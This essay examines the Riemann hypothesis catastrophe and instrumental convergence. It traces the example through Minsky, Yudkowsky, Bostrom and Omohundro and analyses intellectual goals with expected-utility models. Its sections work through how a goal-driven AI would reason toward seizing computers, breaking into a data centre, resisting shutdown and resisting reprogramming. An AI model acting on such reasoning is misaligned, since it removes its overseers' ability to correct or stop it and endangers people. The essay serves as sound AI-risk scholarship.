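# Purely intellectual goals and resource acquisition in superintelligent agents

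## The Riemann hypothesis machine and where the example came from

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine, one that far exceeds any human at reasoning and planning. Someone asks the machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The machine concludes that more computing power would improve its chances, so it takes apart the Solar System, including the Earth and everyone on it, and turns the matter into computers. The machine is not hostile to people, but it can use the atoms in their bodies to work on the problem.

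The story illustrates a more general argument, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in works from 2008 onwards. They hold that a sufficiently capable agent would try to gain resources and stay in existence almost regardless of its final goal, because both help to achieve nearly any goal. In the best-known version, the machine makes paperclips, so it has an obvious use for more matter. The Riemann machine is a harder case because its only goal is purely intellectual, to answer a question. Whether the argument still works there depends on what exactly such a goal is about, how much extra computing power helps with a mathematical problem, and whether the machine could ever regard the job as finished.

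### The hypothesis, and why the example is a mathematical one

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all of those other points have a real part of 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the count of primes below a large number *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. Nobody has proved or refuted the hypothesis.

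Few requests seem more harmless than asking a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The answer would be a proof or a counterexample, which would fit in a computer file. The request is not about any physical object or other person, and the truth of a theorem harms nobody. A story in which a machine built to design weapons ends up killing people would show little about machines in general, because its goal was already dangerous. If a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis is dangerous, the danger has to come from the way capable agents pursue goals of any kind.

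### The terms of the argument

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. The Riemann machine's one final goal is the answer, and it wants computers only as a means to that goal. "Wants" here describes how the machine ranks its options and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

The usual formal model gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and has the agent choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

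EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

The sum runs over every outcome *o* that the action *a* might lead to. Suppose the Riemann machine assigns a utility of 1 to each outcome in which it settles the hypothesis and 0 to all the others. An action's expected utility is then its probability of success. People's lives affect the calculation only if they make success more or less likely.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It answers the objection that a machine clever enough to dismantle planets would also see that a theorem doesn't justify doing so. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains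 and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom made a similar argument about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and even if they motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

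Bostrom acknowledged limits to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose, although Bostrom thought a simple goal would be easier to build in than anything like human values.

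His second thesis is instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would have many of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom listed five: preserving oneself, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He claimed only that these would raise the chances of success for a "wide range" of final goals in a wide range of situations, so "many" intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. That leaves room for exceptions, and a purely intellectual goal might be one of them.

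### What Minsky said, and how anyone knows

The example is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in a single sentence, without a date or occasion, that Minsky once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, phrases the idea slightly differently and says only that it "possibly originates" with Minsky.

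The natural place to look for the original example is Minsky's afterword to *True Names*, a story by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a version dated 1 October 1984, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing programs line by line and would instead express their intentions and leave the rest to other programs. He thought this risky, because the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the greater the risk that they will find out too late that it misread their goals. He illustrated this with Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The Monkey's Paw*. His strongest warning was about goal-achieving programs that make themselves steadily more powerful. With those, he wrote, it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the machines to put their own goals ahead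 of ours.

Minsky's 1984 afterword states the general worry in strong terms, but it doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis, any other mathematical problem, or a machine that turns matter into computers. The tales Minsky chose also make a somewhat different point. In *The Monkey's Paw*, the wish comes true in a way the wisher never meant. The Riemann machine understands its task and does exactly that task, but causes harm through what it uses up along the way. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk fittingly cites the afterword in its entry on Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), where machines ordered to guard people from harm end up interfering with every part of human life.

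The closest thing to testimony comes from K. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology researcher, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. In a historical note in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalled a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. Minsky added that a machine trying to play perfect chess could likewise arrive at the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers.

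The remark about the infant explains the other one: an agent with a modest final goal may adopt an enormous subgoal to achieve it. Chess also fits, because playing it perfectly is a mathematical problem. The rules already determine the best result each side can force, but finding it is hard because the number of positions to search is astronomical. Minsky's chess machine is therefore closely related to the Riemann machine, though it consumes the universe, while Russell and Norvig's version consumes only the Earth.

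This account is one man's memory, written down some 25 years later. In a talk in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) says that he and Minsky discussed AI safety around 1990 and that Minsky urged him to write up the ideas. This supports the setting, but the talk does not repeat the example. Minsky may have used chess on one occasion and the Riemann hypothesis on another, or the chess example may have changed in the retelling. No first-hand text by Minsky with the Riemann version seems to have turned up, so for now the safest conclusion is that he very probably had the idea by about 1990, but that we have only second-hand reports that he used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate it.

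Biographical accounts add that Minsky later called such scenarios "hard to take seriously" because he expected people to test an AI system thoroughly before using it. This remark is also second-hand here. If it is accurate, it shows that he doubted engineers would ever release such a machine, but not that he doubted it would behave as described.

### The first full treatment, in 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the scenario and gave the first detailed analysis of it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length treatise on how to design a benevolent AI, calls it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". In this version, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis. As a subgoal, the AI turns all the matter in the Solar System into computronium (matter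 arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows), killing humanity in the process.

He introduced the story as a variant of one of the "most frequently asked" ways for a friendly design to fail, and earlier in the treatise he attributed it to an imaginary sceptic. He did not present it as his own invention, so people interested in the subject were already passing it around by the middle of 2001.

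Yudkowsky added that the catastrophe could come about in two quite different ways. In one, the AI has good final goals, which he called supergoals, and takes up the Riemann hypothesis only because a person asked for a proof. Dismantling the Solar System would then defeat the AI's own goals, including giving that person the proof. He compared this mistake to putting on one's shoes before one's socks. An AI could make it by failing to look far enough ahead, and he thought a fairly simple rule of thumb would help. The rule would check how many grams of matter an action would affect and trigger a much more thorough search for consequences when the number is large. He also argued that an AI able to convert a solar system would be intelligent enough to notice the problem, and that researchers would see many smaller mistakes of the same type in the laboratory first.

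The other way is to make solving the Riemann hypothesis the AI's supergoal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" from the designers. People want many other things besides a solution. It matters to them because there is someone to tell, and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. A machine given the same want as a supergoal would lack that context. Yudkowsky warned that subtler forms of this error were common among people who hoped to control an AI by giving it fixed orders.

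His reassurances apply only to the first case, an AI with good final goals. Such an AI makes a mistake when it destroys the Solar System, and more intelligence should help it avoid mistakes. An AI whose only final goal is to resolve the Riemann hypothesis makes no mistake by its own standard, so more intelligence would only make its plan work better. Small failures in the laboratory might still warn the designers, but in this case by revealing the machine's goal.

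A few pages later Yudkowsky described what he called convergent subgoals, which arise under many supergoals without anyone designing them in. His main example was the acquisition of "personal effectiveness". This is recognisably the thesis that Bostrom named eleven years later. As exceptions, Yudkowsky noted that a mind whose goal is to end its own existence will not try to survive, and that a mind has no further reason to exist once it has fulfilled a goal that no future event can undo. He did not apply the second exception to the Riemann machine, although proving a theorem looks very much like a goal of that type.

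Bostrom first used the example in the same period. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a survey of ways humanity might end whose first version dates from 2001, gave it two sentences under the heading of badly programmed superintelligence. The designers mistakenly make a subgoal into a supergoal. They tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, which Bostrom did not specify, and it turns the matter of the Solar System into a "giant calculating device", killing the person who asked. The diagnosis matches Yudkowsky's second case, but the absurdity is plainer here because nobody is left to receive the answer. Bostrom roughly ranked sudden extinction scenarios by probability and placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that our world is a simulation that someone switches off.

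### From a design error to a general tendency

In these early texts the catastrophe follows from a particular blunder by the designers. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) instead traces the danger to the nature of systems that pursue goals. It opens with a chess-playing robot and argues that, unless its designers take great care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody programs these behaviours in. Omohundro called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

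Omohundro's chess robot and Minsky's machine both play chess but have little else in common. Minsky's machine needs a colossal amount of computation because perfect play requires it, so its need for resources comes from the difficulty of the task. Omohundro's robot merely plays chess, and he noted that it can't play once it has been switched off. His example shifts the emphasis from the demands of one hard problem to what an agent stands to lose if anyone interferes with it. Bostrom called Omohundro's work pioneering but objected to the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that a strong will might resist. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but do it because failing to would get in the way of many other things they want.

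In the same paper, Bostrom replaced the mathematical problem with a calculation. His agent "places final value on nothing but calculating the decimals of pi". He argued that nobody should assume such an agent would leave humanity alone. It would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to remove threats to itself and its goal, and humans are both a possible threat and a source of matter. Bostrom also made the danger conditional, which the earlier versions had not. The agent might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yielded the most digits, but it would change its conduct at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity. Its earlier good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of how it would act later.

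Pi has infinitely many digits, so an agent calculating them always has a reason to acquire more computers. This makes pi a cleaner and easier example than a theorem, for which one proof is enough. Bostrom dealt separately with goals that look finite, using the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips and which keeps checking that it has made them.

The Riemann hypothesis appears by name again in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 8 covers what he called malignant failures, which destroy humanity's prospects along with the project that went wrong. A summary of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists three kinds: perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion and mind crime. In perverse instantiation, the machine achieves its goal in a way its programmers would hate, as in the old stories about wishes. In infrastructure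 profusion, it converts large parts of the reachable universe into equipment that serves some goal. Bostrom put the Riemann machine in the second category. These two labels separate the worry in Minsky's afterword from the one in the Riemann story.

*Superintelligence* reached far more readers than any of the earlier texts, which is probably why people so often credit Bostrom with the example, but the name and the computronium were in Yudkowsky's treatise thirteen years before. In their earlier texts, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had a person ask the machine for a solution, and they needed a designer's error to explain why the machine pursued nothing else. In *Superintelligence*, the machine simply has the final goal of evaluating the hypothesis, and the atoms it converts include those of whoever once cared about the answer. This change matters because it sets aside the question of how anyone could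 be so careless and leaves the question of what an agent with such a goal would have reason to do.

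## What a purely intellectual goal is a goal about

No agent can change whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, no matter how many resources it acquires. So it is unclear at first what a machine that cares only about the hypothesis would have reason to do.

Aristotle made the same observation with an older theorem in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. He wrote that nobody deliberates about eternal things, such as the fact that the diagonal of a square is incommensurable with its side, meaning that no ratio of whole numbers gives their relative lengths. People deliberate about what their own efforts can bring about. They may wish for other things, such as victory for a particular actor in a competition, but they can't choose them.

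The formal model gives the same result. Let *H* be the statement that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to outcomes in which *H* holds and 0 to the rest. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = P(*H* | *a*) = P(*H*)

because building a computer doesn't make the hypothesis any likelier to be true. Every action scores the same, including doing nothing. The agent wouldn't even have a reason to look for a proof. Say it is 90 per cent confident of *H* and could run a search that is certain to settle the matter. It expects a proof with probability 0.9 and a refutation with probability 0.1, so its average confidence after the search is 0.9 again.

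A goal gives the machine something to do only if it concerns an event that the machine's actions can make more or less likely, such as finding a proof, writing it down, or giving it to the person who asked. A mathematician who wonders whether to pay for more computer time is deliberating in Aristotle's sense, because finding the proof depends partly on what she does, even though the truth of the theorem doesn't.

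Finding a proof happens at a particular time and place, in some piece of matter. A machine stores the proof as a pattern of charges in a memory chip. A power cut could prevent the machine from finding it, and a fire could erase it. So even the goal of settling a theorem is a goal about a tiny part of the physical world. The same is true of wanting a true belief, because the believer is part of the world.

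The philosopher Jane Friedman writes in *The Interrogative Structure of Inquiry* that inquiry is something people do in the fullest sense, and that finding lost keys or extraterrestrial life takes bodily as well as mental action. She also accepts that some inquiry involves only thinking, but a machine still needs hardware and electricity for that kind of inquiry.

### What it is to want to know

If a purely intellectual goal is about an event, the obvious candidate is someone coming to know the answer. Philosophers disagree about what it is to want that. In *Inquiry and Belief*, Friedman (2019) distinguishes inquiring from merely behaving like an inquirer. An actor preparing for a role could spend all day copying a detective's actions without caring who robbed the bank, and so would lack the detective's aim. Friedman holds that this aim belongs to a family of attitudes directed at questions,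 which includes curiosity, wondering and deliberating. On her account, someone who wonders who robbed the bank has that question open in her mind and need not be thinking about her own knowledge.

Friedman tests the idea on variations of a murder case investigated by the fictional Inspector Morse. In one, Morse is the killer and keeps investigating to avoid suspicion, but he isn't wondering who did it. In another, an old enemy has planted false memories and evidence, so Morse is convinced that he is the killer although he is innocent. He isn't wondering either, because his false belief settles the question for him as firmly as knowledge would. Friedman concludes that nobody ought to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. She still allows double-checking, but says a fully rational checker suspends the belief first.

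Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends the more traditional view that curiosity is a desire to know, and so a desire about one's own state of mind. Friedman had objected that simple animals seem curious without having any notion of their own knowledge, and that people can be curious about things they don't want to know, such as what is inside a box that kills anyone who finds out. Haziza replies that desires can conflict. Just as someone on a diet may want chocolate but not eat it, someone may want to know what is in the box but leave it shut because they want even more to live.

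An artificial agent whose only final goal was to learn what was inside the box would have no other desire to weigh against its curiosity. If learning the contents once were enough to achieve the goal, the agent would open the box, and it would care about its own survival only until it had learned what was inside.

On both views of curiosity, some state such as knowledge satisfies it, and a designer who writes a utility function has to say which state. In *Intentions and Inquiry*, Daniel Friedman (2024) describes inquiry as acting on an intention to answer a question, where the intention specifies, at least vaguely, what would close the inquiry. One person may intend to form a belief about the answer, while another intends to become certain of it. Two machines investigating the same hypothesis could differ in the same way, and the one that only had to form a belief would stop much earlier.

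### Four kinds of intellectual goal

Only some purely intellectual goals are about one question. This section distinguishes four kinds, each with a simple utility function. A goal is bounded if its value to the agent has an upper limit. It is satiable if the agent can reach a state after which more resources add nothing it values.

| Kind of goal | A simple utility function | Bounded? | Satiable? |
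| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-question: settle one stated question | U = 1 if the agent ever settles the question, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Endless-computation: carry a calculation ever further | U = *n*, the number of successive digits of pi computed | No | No |
| Knowledge-maximising: learn as much as possible | U = Σ *w*(*q*), the total weight of all questions *q* answered | Depends on the weights | No |
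| Accuracy: hold beliefs as close to the truth as possible | U = 1 − (*p* − *v*)², where *p* is the agent's confidence in a statement and *v* is 1 if it is true, 0 if false | Yes, for one statement | Only if the agent can become fully certain |

The same utility function also fits a single question that is not mathematical, such as Bostrom's example of a machine whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Once the agent has settled its question, the utility is 1 whatever happens next, so the function has a natural stopping point. The agent may still assign some probability to having made a mistake, which could make another check look worthwhile.

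Philosophers find such a stopping point troubling in people. Brown notes in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism* that if inquiry aims at knowledge, someone who knows the answer has met the aim and apparently ought to turn down further evidence, since it might mislead her and make her lose that knowledge. This looks like dogmatism in a scientist, but the designers of a Riemann machine might want the machine to behave this way.

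The digits of pi have no such stopping point, and bounding the utility function doesn't create one. Suppose U = *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of digits computed. U never reaches 1. After a million digits it is about 0.999999, and the next digit adds about a trillionth. An agent that values nothing else will still take that gain whenever it gives up nothing to get it. A goal can therefore be bounded without being satiable. To make the goal satiable, the designers would have to cap the count, for instance by giving full marks for a trillion digits and no extra credit for more. They would also have to define what counts as progress, because if the function rewarded each act of computing a digit, the agent could compute the first digit over and over.

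The same distinction applies to a knowledge-maximising goal with an endless list of questions. If every answered question has a weight of 1, the total has no limit. If the weights shrink fast enough, the total is limited. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for example, it can never exceed 1, even though there is always another question to answer.

The goal of maximising knowledge can also conflict with wanting the answer to one particular question. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" means "to do with inquiry"), Friedman (2020) describes spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. In that hour she could learn a vast amount about the people and traffic around her, or draw conclusions from what she already knows, but to get the count right she has to ignore nearly all of this. A knowledge-maximiser might well stop counting if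 the street offered more knowledge per hour.

An agent whose goal is to answer a single question values other knowledge only as a means to that answer. Bostrom points out that in the standard model, information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing to an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Thinking also uses resources, so such an agent might prefer less knowledge or even less intelligence. He compares it to the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

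An accuracy goal doesn't require the agent to settle any question. When an agent's confidence in a truth rises from 50 to 90 per cent, its score rises from 0.75 to 0.99. Only complete certainty in the truth earns the full score, but the remaining gain is small. Beddor (2024), in *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, argues that human inquiry has an aim of this type. He thinks that if people can know things without being absolutely certain of them, then knowledge can't be what inquiry aims at. He proposes that inquiry aims to maximise the epistemic value of our degrees of confidence.

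The score in the table covers one statement. If the agent adds up its scores over an open-ended list of statements, the total has no upper limit and the goal becomes much more like wanting to know everything. The subject matter also makes a difference. An agent that wants accurate beliefs about tomorrow's traffic could improve its score by blocking the roads, but it can't make prime numbers easier to predict by changing them.

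### Who has to know the answer

The goal "Settle the Riemann hypothesis" is still ambiguous about who, if anyone, must know the answer. The utility function could assign a 1 to outcomes in which the agent itself knows the answer, those in which someone knows it, or those in which a correct output exists, even if no one has read it.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, would have recognised the output version as an intellectual goal, though it may sound too thin to count as one. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) imagined a computer that prints books of logarithms to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books, but nobody ever looks up most of the figures. Popper held that each figure still contains objective knowledge, just as a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left. It mattered to him that someone could understand the book, even if nobody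 ever does.

An output goal needs careful wording. A machine asked only for a correct answer to the Riemann hypothesis could print "true" on one sheet of paper and "false" on another, and one of the sheets would be correct. To rule this out, the designers would have to ask for a valid proof or refutation, which the machine would have to work out.

The three versions often lead to the same actions, but they lead to different ones in unusual situations, such as when a rival is about to publish a proof. If the agent wants only that someone knows the answer, the rival is helping it, and the agent might even hand over its own computers if the rival could use them better. The output version also gives the agent no reason to interfere. An agent that wants to know the answer itself has a reason to stay in existence until it can read the proof, but no reason to stop the rival. The agent would have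 a motive for sabotage only if the designers wrote a narrower goal, such as that this machine must find the proof first. That motive would come from wanting to be first rather than from wanting the answer.

Suppose someone is about to shut the agent down, but a copy of it will carry on. The agent and the copy each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a proof. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 per cent. If the goal is that someone knows the answer, or that a correct output exists, the agent's survival adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success when there is a copy and 60 when there isn't. If both would search through the same ideas in the same order, they succeed or fail together, and keeping the original running adds nothing. Under these two versions of the goal, the agent has a reason to survive only to the extent that its own work makes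 success more likely, though it does have a reason to see that something continues the work. This fits Bostrom's remark that software agents able to duplicate themselves need not care much about any particular implementation, and that the survival of the goal may matter more to them.

For an agent that wants to know the answer itself, however, the copy's success may not count, depending on what the designers meant by "itself". If they meant this particular running process, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown even when other copies would find the answer. If they meant any system with the same memories and goals, one copy finding the answer could be enough.

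The agent might also be able to make itself feel certain without any proof, like the Morse with the planted memories, by writing a high number into the part of its memory that stores its confidence. If the utility function rewards confidence alone, this is by far the easiest way to succeed, and it takes no extra computers. If the function rewards knowledge, an agent that judges the plan by its present goal will reject it, because it can foresee that it would end up convinced without knowing anything. The trick doesn't help an agent whose goal is that a proof exists, and it lowers the expected score of an agent whose goal is accuracy. If that agent is 90 per cent confident, it expects a score of 0.91 if it leaves its confidence alone and 0.9 if it makes itself certain.

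Whether an agent needs to survive also depends on whether its goal is to reach a certain state once or to remain in it. Popper imagined two disasters that destroy every machine and everything people have learned. One of them spares the libraries and people's ability to learn from them, so nobody knows any theorems afterward, but the written proofs still exist. An agent whose goal is that a proof continues to exist would still be achieving its goal. An agent whose goal is that someone continues to know the proof would have failed, at least until people learned it again from the books. If the goal is that the agent, rather than someone else, continues to know the answer, the agent has to survive indefinitely. If any of these goals only had to be met once, the agent would have no further reason to survive after that.

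### A standing goal and a task on request

People often work hard on questions that don't interest them. Daniel Friedman describes a disenchanted scientist who runs experiments on an assigned question without being curious about the answer. He counts her as a genuine inquirer because she intends to answer it. In Haziza's example, a boss sends someone to find out how many stairs a building has. He wants to know only because of the boss, so he can stop counting if the boss loses interest.

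An agent with a standing goal wants the answer for its own sake, so for that agent the same message from the boss is an obstacle. Yudkowsky's two versions of the catastrophe differ in the same way. A request also normally involves someone meant to benefit from the answer. In *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, Habgood-Coote rejects the usual view that a speaker who asks a question wants to resolve her own ignorance and directs the hearer to supply the answer. He prefers to see a question as a proposal to inquire together. On either view, killing the person who asked would defeat the purpose of asking.

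A task done on request is not automatically safe. Haziza also imagines a large cash prize for the first person to find out the number of stairs. The counter then has a reason to delay everyone else, even though he doesn't care about stairs. If he only wants to please his boss, he might make up a plausible number. How an agent carries out a task depends on the final goal that led it to accept the task.

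One advantage of requests and passing interests over standing goals is that the agent can let them go. Friedman (2020), in *Zetetic Epistemology*, describes walking along a waterfront and wondering why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S.". She is busy with her walk, so she drops the question, and looks up the answer only a week later, when she wins a boat and has to name it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who wants an end must take the means to it or may give up the end instead. If giving up the end is allowed, the walker does nothing wrong when she drops the question. The Riemann machine could drop its question too, but doing so would usually make an answer less likely, which by its own standard is a reason not to.

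## From wanting an answer to wanting resources and survival

The goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis gives a machine something to bring about, but it takes several more steps to conclude that the machine would seize computers or power stations. Applied to a purely intellectual goal, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. How well the agent can expect to achieve its goal depends on how much computing it does.
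2. Computing takes matter, energy and time.
3. More matter, energy and time would raise the agent's expected utility.
4. The agent values nothing else enough to outweigh this gain.
5. The agent can work out how to acquire these resources, and can do so at a cost smaller than the gain.
6. The agent will therefore try to acquire them.

The conclusion follows if the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The fourth premise is true by definition of a machine whose only final goal is to settle one question. For that machine, a drawback is anything that lowers its chance of success, so it can compare benefits and drawbacks directly.

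Suppose the machine has a 60 per cent chance of settling the hypothesis with its present computers, and would have a 70 per cent chance if it also controlled a neighbouring data centre. It could break in, but if the owners catch it they will switch it off for good. If *q* is the probability that the break-in works, breaking in is the better option only if

0.7*q* > 0.6

which means that *q* has to be above about 86 per cent. If the owners would merely restrict the machine, leaving it with a 50 per cent chance of settling the hypothesis, then any *q* above 50 per cent is enough. And if the machine can simply ask for the computers, with no penalty for asking, it should ask even if the owners will almost certainly refuse. Trying to acquire resources can therefore mean anything from a polite request to theft, depending on the circumstances.

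### Staying switched on

The same argument applies to survival, because a machine can't look for a proof while it is switched off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates this with a line he credits to Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot that understands this has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't value its own existence. But if the Riemann machine's goal is only that someone knows the answer, it has no reason to resist a replacement that would make better use of the same hardware.

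Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that evolution gave people a drive to survive and that a machine would have one only if someone built it in. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence brings a fear of death with it. Bostrom accepts that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, but he claims it would still have an instrumental reason to survive whenever it could do something for its goal later on. A pocket calculator has no such reason, because it doesn't choose its outputs by predicting what they will lead to. LeCun's objection therefore holds for systems that don't plan, which Bostrom's argument doesn't cover.

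### Keeping the same goal

If its owners reprogrammed the Riemann machine to care only about chess, its chance of ever settling the hypothesis would fall from 60 per cent to perhaps 5 per cent, the chance that it would still stumble on a proof. This would be a large loss under its present utility function, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects this step. It distinguishes means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality. The paper argues that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because by the time it fails to pursue the goal, it no longer has that goal.

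Their view draws support from the wide-scope account of instrumental rationality. Someone who intends an end, believes that a certain step is necessary for it, and doesn't intend to take the step is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to restore coherence on this account: intend the step, drop the end, or stop believing that the step is necessary. It also reports the objection that these don't seem equally rational, since giving up the belief just to escape the conflict looks worse than the other two.

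In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic described a woman, Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and knows that her choice will defeat it. Southan replied to a similar case that an agent can foresee the failure and still regard it as irrelevant, since it will happen after the agent has lost the goal.

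Another participant expressed the disagreement in two formulas. If *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, an agent could maximise either of these:

E[Σ V₀(*s*ₜ)] or E[Σ Vₜ(*s*ₜ)]

An agent that maximises the left-hand sum judges every future moment by its current values, V₀, so it will usually protect them. An agent that maximises the right-hand sum judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it would readily switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve.

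The utility function for a single-question goal, like the left-hand formula, scores the whole future by the present goal, so a machine built to maximise it has a reason to resist reprogramming. Southan said in the discussion that the paper has "a narrow target" and that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The timing problem is a serious objection to the claim that every rational agent would preserve its goals, but it does not remove this machine's reason to do so.

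Bostrom had already described cases in which an agent would change its own final goals. For instance, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others could verify that goal and feel safe making deals with it. A Riemann machine that needed computer time from suspicious owners could have a reason to do this. It might even adopt the goal of leaving people unharmed if doing so gave it a much better chance of finding a proof.

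### Why free information never hurts

A theorem gives some support to the third premise, that more computing would help. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by receiving free information before it decides.

Suppose the Riemann machine has one year of computer time left and can spend it looking for either a proof or a counterexample. It is 80 per cent confident that the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, looking for a proof has a 50 per cent chance of success and looking for a counterexample is bound to fail. If it is false, the chances are reversed. The expected utility is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for looking for a proof and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for looking for a counterexample. Without further information, the machine looks for a proof.

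Now someone offers to run a free numerical test that sometimes produces a warning. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, the hypothesis is true in 80 and false in 20. The test produces a warning in 10 of the 80 and 15 of the 20.

| Result | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Expected utility of looking for a proof | Expected utility of looking for a counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
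| Warning | 10 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| No warning | 70 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| No test | 80 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

After a warning, the machine should switch to looking for a counterexample. The chance of a warning is 25 per cent, so before the machine sees the result, its expected utility is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.467 = 0.425. The test raises its chance of success from 40 to 42.5 per cent.

The same reasoning works for any two actions *a* and *b* and any set of possible results *r*:

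Σ P(*r*) · max[EU(*a* | *r*), EU(*b* | *r*)] ≥ max[EU(*a*), EU(*b*)]

On the left, the agent picks the better action after seeing each result, while on the right it has to pick one action for all of them. An agent that sees the result can always ignore it, so the left side can't be smaller. The two sides are equal if no result would change the agent's choice. For example, if the test produced a warning in only 8 of the 20 possibilities in which the hypothesis is false, looking for a proof would still be better after a warning, so the test would be worth nothing.

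The argument also assumes that getting the information uses no resources. If the test used so much computer time that each search's chance of success fell from 50 to 45 per cent, the expected utility would be about 0.38, and the machine would do better to skip the test.

The proof above also applies to computation if we assume that the machine's present confidence in a mathematical statement equals the average of the confidence it expects to have after a calculation. We need this assumption because, in standard probability theory, a perfectly coherent agent gives every provable statement a probability of 1 and so has nothing to learn from a calculation, while a real machine has to be unsure of statements it hasn't worked out yet. Extra computers give the machine the option of running more calculations. If the computers are free and it can leave them idle, it can't expect to do worse by having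 them.

The result doesn't establish the third premise, because "never worse" doesn't mean "better". It also assumes that nobody reacts to what the agent knows. As Bostrom points out, the standard model of the value of information leaves out the possibility that others can observe the agent's internal state.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives an example in which this matters. Sia, a superintelligent agent that wants only paperclips, will soon decide whether to hand over one paperclip. Some people have analysed her program and predicted her choice, and their predictions are never wrong. If they predicted that she would hand it over, they have already given her 100 paperclips. They will now tell her what they predicted unless she gives them 90 paperclips. If she hears the prediction, she will have no reason to hand over the paperclip, so they will have predicted that she would keep it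 and given her nothing. If she doesn't hear it, she will see handing over the paperclip as good evidence that she has the 100. She therefore gives them the 90, hands over the one and ends up with nine.

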